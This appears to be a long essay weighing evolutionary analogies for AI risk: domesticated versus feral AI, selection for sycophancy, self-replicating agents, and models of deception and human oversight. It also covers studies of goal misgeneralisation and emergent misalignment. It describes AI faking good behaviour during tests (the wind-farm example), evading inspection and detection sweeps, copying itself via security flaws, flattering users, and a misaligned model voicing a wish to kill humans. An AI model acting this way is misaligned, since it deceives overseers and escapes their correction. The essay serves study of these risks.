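Variation is more directed when engineers have some idea of what a change will do. A mutation is no more likely to occur when it would help than when it would harm, but an aircraft designer who wants more lift knows enough physics to rule out most bad wing designs. Engineers can also make a large change in one step, whereas natural selection mostly works through small ones.

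When features pass sideways, from one company's models to another's, a feature's success depends less on the lineage in which it began. Suppose one company has a careful model that excels at programming, and its rival has a careless model that is mediocre at it. If each model could inherit only from its own predecessors, the careful lineage might win because of its programming, and its carefulness would spread too. If the rival can copy the programming method alone, the careless lineage catches up. But the rival could also copy the safety method, so sideways copying can spread precautions as well as separate them from the products that sell.

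Boudry and Friederich consider deliberate selection the most important difference, and the evidence from the farm foxes supports their view. In the table, these foxes differ from wild ones only in who selects them, and this was enough to produce animals that lick people's hands. A person with foresight can also reject a trait before it does damage, whereas natural selection works only through what happens to the animals.

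But a less Darwinian process isn't necessarily safer. Bacteria can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to their neighbours as well as their offspring, which makes them less typical Darwinian populations and more dangerous to patients. Human selection also varies in how much foresight it involves. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a plan, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Millions of users picking whichever AI system they enjoy more are closer to unconscious breeders than to Belyaev.

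### Going feral

Domestic animals become feral when they escape and start choosing their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think an AI could become feral in a similar way by copying itself without supervision, as a computer virus does. If the copies also varied and competed for computing time or money, natural selection would take over, a prospect that alarms them as it does Hendrycks. They admit that this might happen through human error or by design. Domingos imagined an army setting up such a competition in a walled park, where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners build more of themselves.

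Several of Trut's tame foxes escaped from the farm for days, but all of them eventually came back. She thought they probably couldn't have survived in the wild. A runaway AI would also be limited by what it depends on, since it needs computers and electricity. This would limit an AI less than it did the foxes, though, because a program could run just as well on somebody else's computer as on its maker's, while an escaped fox would have to learn to hunt.

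Control can also be partial. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard them as incompletely domesticated. Human control would be similarly limited if an AI designed its own successor and a company only approved the result. The company could still reject the successor, but it wouldn't have designed it and might not understand it.

Boudry and Friederich add that an AI which escaped human control might never undergo blind selection, because a very intelligent system could plan its own development. They see no reason why it would submit to a "bumbling process" of trial and error. They may be right, but this should not reassure humans much, because the AI would then be the breeder and, by their own argument, the result would depend on what it wanted.

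### Feigned tameness

A fox can't work out why some foxes are bred and others are killed for their fur, but an advanced AI might understand exactly how its developers choose between models. If it had aims they wouldn't like, it could behave well until they had released it, so they would select the models that pretend best along with those whose aims they would approve of.

Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would try this, but they reply that it must already be selfish to have anything to hide. The objection therefore seems circular as an explanation of where selfishness comes from. They add that a properly Darwinian version would need each generation of AI to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

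Whether this reply works depends on what they mean by "selfish". They call an AI selfish to the extent that its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, so that it wants to exist whatever its designers want. Instrumental convergence gives an AI a motive to deceive even if it isn't selfish in this sense, but they set that aside at the start as beyond the scope of their paper.

Imagine an AI that runs a wind farm and cares only about how much electricity the farm produces over its lifetime. Its developers also want it to stop the turbines when birds come near, and they will retrain it if it fails a test of this. After retraining, the farm would produce 95 units a year instead of 100. The AI could stop for birds during the test and ignore them afterwards. If the developers caught it, they would install a stricter system that produced only 80. With a chance *d* of being caught,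 pretending gives an expected

*100(1 − d) + 80d = 100 − 20d*

units a year. This is more than 95 whenever *d* is below 25%. The AI attaches no value to its own existence, yet it has a reason to fake its good behaviour.

So the charge of circularity defeats the claim that selection created the selfishness, but it doesn't show that feigned tameness is unlikely. To have a motive for feigning it, an AI needs only a goal that differs from its developers' and extends beyond the test. Training could accidentally produce such a goal, because several goals can fit the same behaviour. Boudry and Friederich concede that their argument doesn't rule out catastrophes of this type.

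Developers can also reduce or remove the AI's motive to pretend by checking more often and by getting its goals nearly right, even if not exactly right. If the AI would lose only one unit of electricity by being retrained, instead of five, pretending is worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is below 5%.

Selection still affects which wrong goals survive. Suppose that out of 100 candidate models, 90 want what their developers want and ten have other goals, which five of them show and five hide. A behavioural test removes the five that show their goals. The share with wrong goals falls from 10% to 5.3%, but all the models that still have wrong goals hide them, so repeating the test would not remove them. The developers would need a different kind of evidence, such as Trut got by measuring the foxes' stress hormones as well as watching them wag their tails.

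### Selection for pleasing users

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects instrumental convergence outright. Living things must keep repairing and feeding themselves or die, and natural selection gave them internal signals that warn of this danger. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen argues that language models have no such drive to stay alive. If the electricity fails, they stop, and data centre staff deal with it. On this account, their goals come from users, and companies keep the models that users find useful.

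Heylighen also thinks that an all-powerful AI pursuing a single goal is impossible in practice. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe, and the real world is far more complicated. An AI trying to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and more other obstacles than it could ever list.

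But Deep Blue, whose only goal was to win at chess, couldn't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either, and it still beat the world champion by concentrating on promising moves. Likewise, an AI doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to identify being switched off as one.

A better part of Heylighen's argument is that language models learn from human writing which steps are relevant, and absorb human values along the way. Heylighen is confident that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. This seems right for such a bizarre step, but many harmful steps are ordinary in human writing. In Heylighen's example, an assistant might try to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss with. Heylighen proposes training models to refuse such steps, so usefulness alone evidently doesn't make them refuse.

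According to Heylighen, selection for usefulness produces AI systems that are submissive and sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. Heylighen calls this the opposite of selfish but still sees a danger in it. Chatbots have agreed with people who had paranoid or self-destructive ideas and encouraged them to go further, and some of those people developed psychosis or took their own lives.

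A small preference for flattery is enough for selection to favour it. Suppose users compare a frank assistant with a flattering one on 100 questions. On 80 of them the user is right, both assistants agree with the user, and preferences split evenly. On the other 20 the user is wrong. The frank assistant corrects the mistake, the flattering one goes along with it, and users prefer the flattering answer 12 times. Overall, users prefer the flattering assistant in 52 of the 100 comparisons.

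| When users choose | Prefer the flattering assistant | Prefer the frank assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 52 | 48 |
| A month later | 45 | 55 |

In the second row, we assume that many users have discovered their mistakes by then, and only five of the 20 still prefer the flattering answer. The users are the same in both rows, but a company that collects ratings immediately will keep the flattering assistant, while one that waits a month will keep the frank one. Domingos's "slight edge in serving us better" may therefore be a slight edge in appearing to serve us better.

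A flattering AI can be submissive and still be selfish in the biologists' sense. Boudry and Friederich joke that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders into copying them by producing irresistibly cute puppies. They consider this description gratuitous because human taste is enough to explain the floppy ears, and the owners get a dog they like. A flattering assistant also spreads by appealing to people's taste, but it can leave its users worse off.

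Docility suits a pet, which doesn't have to give advice. People ask AI systems questions such as whether to stop taking their medicine, so they need a system that will sometimes contradict them. They also need it to refuse some of its users, such as those who want help building a bomb. Trainers already expect something similar of guide dogs, which learn to disobey a command that would take their owner into traffic.

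Developers could select for this too, for instance by scoring assistants on whether they correct users' mistakes. They would then have to keep the frank version even when customers rated the flattering one higher.

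## Populations of AI systems that copy, vary and compete

Developers can keep a frank assistant only as long as they decide which systems get copied. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that people could lose that control over "evolvable AI", AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may emerge soon, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes behind the paper.

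### The warning and Boudry's answer

Szathmáry helped develop the theory of major evolutionary transitions, in which things that used to reproduce separately start to reproduce as a unit, as when single cells formed the first animals. The three researchers suggest that evolvable AI could bring another change of this size. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they call it a possible "Life 2.0". They think the milestone to watch for is the point at which AI can evolve greater complexity by itself. Viruses do a lot of harm without any intelligence, and the researchers think AI that reaches this point might also be dangerous long before it exceeds human intelligence.

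The paper separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry welcomes this distinction as nearly the same as the one he and Friederich drew between domesticated and feral AI. An example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world from the early 1990s in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of those parasites.

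Müller and his co-authors think some AI development is becoming more like an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it and tests the result. Agents that code better are also better at modifying themselves. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have descendants, and that none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. He seems right about this, so the Darwin Gödel Machine is still a case of breeding.

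The paper's better argument is that breeding itself may become unsafe. Farmers select cows for milk, which doesn't make them better at opening gates, but developers select AI for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program's skill is useless outside chess, while an agent that is good at finding flaws in software could find flaws in the software that confines it. As Boudry says, greater ability doesn't give an AI a reason to escape, but it does make it more dangerous to be wrong about whether the AI has one.

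Müller and his co-authors also object that developers aren't the only breeders. When a company publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, competitors and criminals can all copy and modify it. Boudry compares this to medieval crops and dogs, which thousands of people bred for different purposes without a central plan. He thinks this variety of preferences makes it less likely that all AI will end up selfish. That may be true of the average AI, but dog breeding also produced some fighting dogs, and one dangerous line of AI could be enough to cause harm if it can spread without its owner's help.

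If AI did start to spread like that, attempts to remove it would select for copies that are hard to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million runaway copies include ten that a security tool can't detect. Each sweep deletes 99% of the detectable copies, and all the survivors double before the next sweep. After three sweeps, about four detectable copies and 40 undetectable ones remain, so the tool now misses most of the population.

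The example also gives some support to Boudry, who expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, as with computer viruses. The 44 remaining copies would have to double more than 14 times to get back to a million, and defenders could use that time to build another tool.

Boudry adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but a parasite usually needs its host alive. An AI that needed only computers and electricity, and could maintain both, wouldn't have that reason for restraint. Boudry acknowledges that humans hunted several large animal species to extinction, but he expects domesticated AIs to help people against feral ones.

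### What the reply adds

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which argued that the three researchers had overstated how close the danger was. They replied in July in *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). They argued that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding no disasters, but a billion tasks in ordinary use would produce about 1,000.

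In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is a risk but repeats his point that breeders managed without knowing any genetics. Their success is weak evidence about rare failures in AI, because one badly bred dog can't hurt a whole country as one AI failure might.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution has also harmed people, such as children who went blind from vitamin A deficiency because of opposition to genetically modified rice. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and he thinks a release will probably happen at some point. The two sides therefore disagree more about how urgent action is than about what to do.

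Their disagreement about deception matters more. Boudry argues that a moth's deceptive wing pattern serves an interest because moths with better patterns leave more descendants, whereas a deployed model's spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. The claim about models seems too strong, because developers decide which models to release and build on partly from test scores and users' ratings. If deceptive behaviour raises those scores, it affects which models spread, as it did among Ofria's organisms.

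Müller and two colleagues offer two studies as signs that uncontrolled evolution may be near. In one, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in the other they made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. Müller and colleagues say that neither behaviour resulted from evolution, but they think self-copying could allow evolution to begin.

### Where heritable differences come from

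Lewontin's conditions for evolution require variation as well as copying. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that when a model copies its own file, the copy is perfect, so its descendants never differ and selection has nothing to act on.

Hintze tested other forms of reproduction on tiny models, with at most about 1.2 million parameters, in a closed environment. Each model's offspring learned from a text its parent produced, and the parent's occasional mistakes served as mutations. In one lineage, 43 of 60 offspring over three generations inherited the text exactly. The other 17 had errors, all of which prevented further reproduction. Hintze then added a stretch of text with no function. A mistake there did no damage, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

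Variation in a language model can be heritable. In Hintze's experiments, selection improved such models and reduced their mutation rates. A language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its own mutation rate to zero, which would end its evolution. Hintze judges that technical and economic obstacles still prevent a large language model from reproducing by teaching its offspring.

This makes runaway self-copying less Darwinian than it sounds, but identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour. Two copies of a model behave differently if they have different instructions, memories or tools, and a copy can pass these on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to look at the whole system around a model. They propose checking for five properties:

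- The system can start new copies by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting or further training.
- Some versions do better than others, for instance by earning more or by evading removal.
- The system has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

They would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep records of descent, as breeders keep pedigrees, and to tie each release decision to fixed limits, such as a ban on acquiring cloud computing without supervision.

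### Agents that sell arithmetic

An experiment from October 2026 had three of those properties, since it passed on instructions, varied them and removed the agents that did badly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, typically multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Every agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question.

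Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they instead paid one unit for every token they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace each one, the researchers' program picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation".

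The researchers never told the agents, or the copy of Claude that rewrote the prompts, how the market worked. The agents had no memory and got no feedback, so they couldn't plan for the market or learn from it.

A control condition had no payments. In each round the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten versions of randomly chosen parents. This shows what repeated rewriting does by itself. The team ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

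| Condition | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The first two markets were about equally harsh at the start. An average agent lost about 215 units a round under the fines and 209 under the token charges, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. But the two markets selected for opposite kinds of prompt. The fines favored prompts with instructions to double-check calculations, while the token charges favored prompts with lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Sonnet 4.6 is much better at multiplying large numbers if it writes out the steps, so the silent agents got most of these multiplications wrong.

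Selection worked quickly in the token market. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control runs. Boudry expects a desire for dominance or survival to take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve. This experiment suggests that useless behaviour can spread in a couple of dozen rounds, but it doesn't contradict him, since no such desire appeared.

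In the control condition, accuracy rose to 67% without selection, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, though with only ten runs the rise could be due to chance. Selection probably accounts for the difference between 67% and 94%. The researchers couldn't show that selection caused the rise in token use in the market with fines. The fall in accuracy in the token market is the clearest result, because rewriting alone, if it had any effect, seems to have raised accuracy.

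In the token market, charging for tokens almost doubled the number of tokens agents wrote for each correct answer, from about 835 at the start (309 ÷ 0.37) to 1,600 by the end (160 ÷ 0.10). In the market with fines, the figure fell to about 470.

Nobody was hurt, and the agents didn't deceive anyone. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the outcome to selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's broad sense, but no agent was pursuing its own interest. That fits the title of a 2026 paper by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. The agents' low accuracy isn't very surprising, because the team chose arithmetic knowing that accuracy and length go together, and the market paid in full for wrong answers. Most people who buy arithmetic would notice the errors, so the experiment is more relevant to work that customers can't easily check,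 where a cheap bad answer may sell as well as a good one.

Deception did appear in another 2026 experiment, by Zonghao Ying and colleagues, in which agents bid for contracts. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. But the deception spread through learning, as each agent reflected on its results and rewrote its own instructions, rather than through some agents replacing others.

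In a third study, by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, agents repeatedly chose whether to donate to one another, and the higher-scoring half passed advice to the next generation. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. The same rules can apparently favour different behaviour in different models, although the study had no control for changes that happen without selection.

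### Humans allocate the computing power

In all these experiments, a program written by people decided how new agents came into being. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a future in which AIs design their own successors and people decide only how much computing power each one's descendants get. His central equation is

*y(t) = (QF)ᵗ y(0)*

Here *y(t)* lists the amount of each program in generation *t*. *F* contains each program's fitness, which is the computing power that humans allocate to its descendants. *Q*, which humans do not control, contains the probability that one program will design another. In each generation, the model multiplies each program's amount by its fitness and divides the result among the successors that program designs.

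Harris borrows an equation from the geneticist George Price to show how these two parts can work against each other. For any trait *z*, such as honesty,

*change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change between parent and successor*

The first term is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness (*f* divided by its average, *f̄*). It is positive if programs with more of the trait get more computing power. The second term is the average change in the trait from each program to the successors it designs, weighted by the computing power the program received.

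Suppose half of all programs are honest. People give each honest program 1.2 units of computing power and each dishonest one 0.8, which raises the honest share from 50% to 60%. But honest programs design dishonest successors one time in five, and dishonest programs always do. The honest share then falls to 48% (0.6 × 0.8). Honesty becomes less common even though people rewarded it, because design lowers the honest share by twelve percentage points after selection raises it by only ten.

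In Harris's model, fitness need not increase. A program could design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and people can allocate computing power only among the programs that are produced. A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. A program with a fitness of 3 whose descendants all have a fitness of 1 grows threefold in three generations, while one that keeps a fitness of 2 throughout grows eightfold. Testing only the current programs would favour the first, even though its line grows less.

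Harris then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of successors just like itself. Under these assumptions, good designs can't simply get lost, and fitness converges on the highest value the programs can reach.

That isn't necessarily good for people. If people allocate computing power by their own judgement, a program can raise its fitness by being useful or by fooling them. For example, a program with 8 points for usefulness and 3 for deception gets more computing power than an honest one with 10 for usefulness. Harris proves that where deception adds to fitness, evolution selects for both usefulness and deception. He suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task.

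This would help against flattery, but in the arithmetic market, selection by token count, an objective measure, still favored agents that gave wrong answers. Harris himself shows that if there is no limit to how harmful a program can be, catastrophe remains possible even when fitness reaches its maximum. His model also leaves out AIs that communicate with one another or change their designs in response to people's choices. Both behaviors would probably make the problem harder.

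### Butler's hope, with numbers

Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would probably treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test whether natural selection would produce that kindness and find that dependence isn't enough.

Suppose some AIs spend part of their resources on public health. People become richer and buy more computing power for every AI. The AIs that spend nothing on public health benefit just as much and have more resources left, so they spread faster. The restrained fox in its valley had the same problem. Helping people can spread only if people give more support to the AIs that help than to those that don't.

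In the model, AIs belong to lineages whose members share the same weights and equipment. Each generation is one round of training and deployment, in which every member either performs a service for humans or uses all its resources to make more copies. Lo and Zhao call the helpful members "aligned", whatever their motives. Occasionally a failure hits the whole lineage at once, and people then restore some of the members. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, and a fault in something they shared could have stopped them all.

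A lineage's long-run growth depends on *f*, the share of its members that help. Without rewards in normal times, and leaving out constants that are the same for every lineage, it is

*G(f) = p ln(1 − s + k + fr) + (1 − p) ln(1 − fc)*

- *p* is the chance of a shared failure in any generation.
- *c* is the fraction of its resources that a helpful member gives up.
- *s* is the accuracy of human support: people restore a helpful member with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*.
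- *r* = 2*s* − 1 is the difference between those two probabilities.
- *k* is how much the lineage can restore by itself, as a fraction of what people could restore.

The first term covers generations with a failure, when helpful members do better. The second covers normal generations, when they do worse. Growth is highest when the helpful share is

*f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k)/r*

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one.

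In this example, failures happen in one generation out of 20 (*p* = 0.05), helping uses up 10% of a member's resources, people judge correctly 95% of the time, and the lineages can't restore themselves. The best share of helpful members is 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.05/0.9, or about 45%. The table shows three lineages that start at equal size and go through 19 normal generations and one failure. In a normal generation, each self-directed member leaves 1.5 copies and each helpful member leaves 1.35. In a failure, each member that people restore leaves one copy.

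| Members that help | Size after 19 normal generations | Size after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,217 | 111 |
| 45% | 929 | 421 |
| All | 299 | 284 |

The lineage that never helps people is far ahead for 19 generations. Then people restore only 5% of it, and it ends up about a quarter of the size of the mixed lineage. The lineage that always helps also does worse than the mixed one, because it gives up too much in normal times for protection it seldom needs. Helping people therefore works like insurance, and selection favours an intermediate amount of it.

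The result is sensitive to how well people judge and to how much the AIs need them:

| Accuracy of human support | Self-restoration, compared with human support | Share that helps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 50% |
| 95% | None | 45% |
| 80% | None | 18% |
| 74% | None | 0% |
| 95% | One-fifth | 24% |
| 95% | 43% | 0% |

AIs give no help even to people who are right almost three times out of four. If people are right 95% of the time, AIs still lose their reason to help before they can restore themselves half as well as people can restore them.

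Lo and Zhao describe two ways in which AIs could become less dependent on people. First, a lineage might spend resources on its own repair capacity. In this example, a unit of resources spent on helping brings nine units of human restoration (0.9 ÷ 0.1), so selection would favour helping until a unit spent on self-repair returned more than nine, and would then favour no helping at all. Second, AIs might become more numerous. If people can restore only a fixed number of members after a failure, each member's share shrinks as the population grows, so the AIs' own repair capacity becomes relatively more important even if it hasn't improved.

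Regular rewards work much better than rescue. If people also give members they judge helpful a reward worth a fraction *B* of normal output, all members help whenever

*rB ≥ c*

This is Hamilton's rule again, with the accuracy of human judgement in place of relatedness. With 95% accuracy, a reward of about 11% covers the 10% cost. With 60% accuracy, the reward has to be 50%. The condition holds even if the AIs can restore themselves, as long as people can supply something worth that much to them.

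Commercial AI today may be closer to this case, since people pay for systems they find useful and companies build more of them. But the model's *s* includes every mistake people make about which systems help them. Users who preferred the flattering assistant made this kind of mistake, and anyone who bought arithmetic from the silent agents would make it too.

### Conditions that favour helping humans

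Selection favours AI that benefits people when a lineage gains more copies by helping than it loses. In the models, this seems to require people to recognise real help, reward the particular systems that provide it, and control something those systems can't easily get elsewhere. If AIs design their successors, the successors also have to inherit the helpful behaviour often enough.

Even then there may not be enough help. In the example with 95% accuracy, 45% of members help and 55% don't. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI activity harms people, for instance by using resources they need. If each self-directed member does as much harm as a helpful one does good, total harm exceeds total good, and the gap grows as AIs become more numerous relative to people. The human population could then shrink even though selection maintains a lot of helpful behaviour. Perfect judgement would raise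 the helpful share only to 50%, where harm and good are equal. Regular rewards could raise it to 100%.

AIs' dependence on people still gives people some protection in that situation. If AIs can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, so AI numbers and the harm they do also fall. Under the model's assumptions, this stops AI from driving humans to extinction. This protection disappears if AIs can grow by themselves, so Boudry's comparison with parasites fits only AIs that depend on people.

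People also need a reason to keep judging AIs carefully. Checking what an AI does takes time and money, but everybody benefits if it makes AIs more helpful, so each person would rather let others do it. Lo and Zhao treat careful judgement as a heritable human trait that natural selection can eliminate. That seems the least realistic part of their model, since they count 25 to 120 AI generations for every human generation, and governments can pay for inspections long before human heredity changes. Companies, as much as their customers, are tempted to leave the checking to others even without evolution.

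Harsher punishment is a poor substitute for accurate judgement. Lo and Zhao find that when evaluation is imperfect, penalties have to be strong enough to discourage self-directed behaviour but not so strong that faking or evasion becomes the better option. One way this could happen is through mistaken punishment. Suppose that real help costs an AI 10 units and evading inspection costs 15. Inspectors catch 90% of openly self-directed AIs but wrongly penalise 10% of helpful ones:

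| Penalty | Expected cost of open self-direction | Expected cost of real help | Cost of evasion | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 11 | 15 | Open self-direction |
| 20 | 18 | 12 | 15 | Real help |
| 100 | 90 | 20 | 15 | Evasion |

With a penalty of 100, real help again has the lowest expected loss if inspectors wrongly penalise only 1% of helpful AIs, because that loss falls to 11. Lo and Zhao add that any helpfulness the penalties produce will gradually decline once people lift them, unless the AIs still benefit from helping.

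## Trained AI systems as direct evidence

Lo and Zhao had to assume how AI systems would respond to selection. Researchers can also train a system and watch what it does, so they can now check some forecasts drawn from beetles, foxes and human history.

The evolutionary arguments lead to different predictions about trained AI systems. The proxy argument, usually illustrated with contraception, implies that a trained system will pursue something that only correlated with reward during training. The survival argument, which Berglas and Hendrycks make in different ways, implies that systems will favour their own persistence or spread. The domestication argument implies that systems will turn out roughly as the people selecting them want, at least in the ways those people can measure.

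A result that fits one of these arguments shows that evolution was a good guide only if reasoning from evolution gave more reason to expect that result than knowing how neural networks behave would on its own.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on many levels of the game. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

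The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In this example of goal misgeneralisation, the agent kept its abilities in a new situation but pursued a goal that had matched the intended one only in training.

The researchers made the wall permeable to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just heading right. The agent went straight through all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to head right instead of seeking the coin. But the part of its network that estimated future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin, the wall. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them.

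In another test, an agent in a maze scored only by using keys to open chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were now useless. This is a lot like a taste for sugar that developed when sugar was scarce.

These results fit the proxy argument, and Langosco and colleagues compare them to evolution, but they also give an explanation that doesn't rely on that comparison. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, so the reward couldn't determine which one the agent would learn. That depended on which was easier for the network to learn. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, and they already knew of similar shortcuts in other systems. For instance, an image classifier whose training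 images show cows only in fields may recognize cows by the grass.

This explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to include training levels where the two goals require different behavior. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, even though an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 0.2 points per level on average (2% of 10). In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make an agent look for it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the moved coin without any reward information from the new levels.

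The remedy isn't always that easy. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

Both the evolutionary analogy and ordinary machine-learning reasoning predicted the failure, but the machine-learning reasoning also showed when to expect it and how to fix it. The analogy deserves some credit for prompting people to look for the failure. Langosco and colleagues trace discussion of the problem, including the analogy, back to at least 2016, and Hubinger came up with the cheese maze.

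CoinRun is also a rather poor test of systems that learn from human writing, because its agent had no information about what coins are or why anyone might want one. A language model starts its later training with thousands of relevant concepts, including the concept of doing what the user meant.

### Bad code and a bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that those concepts can make things worse. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they collected 6,000 examples of a programming request followed by an answer with a security flaw, with no indication that the code was insecure. They trained GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on these examples and then asked it about other subjects.

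The model praised the Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a woman tired of her husband poison him. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general. The effect seems to be worse in more capable models. GPT-4o mini showed none unless someone asked it for code, while the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rate of about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

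*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

They then used a tool that breaks GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, and found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. One, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better. They think the later training may have drawn on something the model had already learned from its original training text.

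The model could have learned only to write bad code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument by Anna Soligo and colleagues that the broad change is easier to reach through training than the narrow one. Plausibly, a model needs only one adjustment to act like a malicious assistant in every context, but has to learn an exception to be malicious about code and decent about everything else.

None of the evolutionary arguments fits this result very well. In the proxy argument, developers reward something they want and get a substitute for it, but Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code and got other bad behavior as well. In one answer, the model said it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it, which does sound like the survival argument. But training on insecure code doesn't reward a wish to survive, and the model had read plenty of human fiction about murderous computers.

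The nearest parallel is Belyaev's theory that breeding foxes for tameness also gave them floppy ears, though the evidence for it turned out to be weak. As in the theory, training a model to write insecure code changed other traits that nobody had selected, but the theory wouldn't have helped anyone predict that the model would praise Nazis.

Machine-learning researchers didn't predict it either. It came out of a project on whether models can describe their own behaviour, and Betley called it "a totally accidental finding". Researchers have since become much better at predicting it. For example, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training can help predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards. The comparison with evolution wouldn't lead to a forecast that specific.

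### How lasting the effect is

Wang and colleagues eliminated the misbehaviour on their tests by training the model on about 200 good examples. There are reasons to doubt both how robust the misbehaviour was and how completely the training removed it.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to repair a model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, models could cycle repeatedly between misbehaving and recovering.

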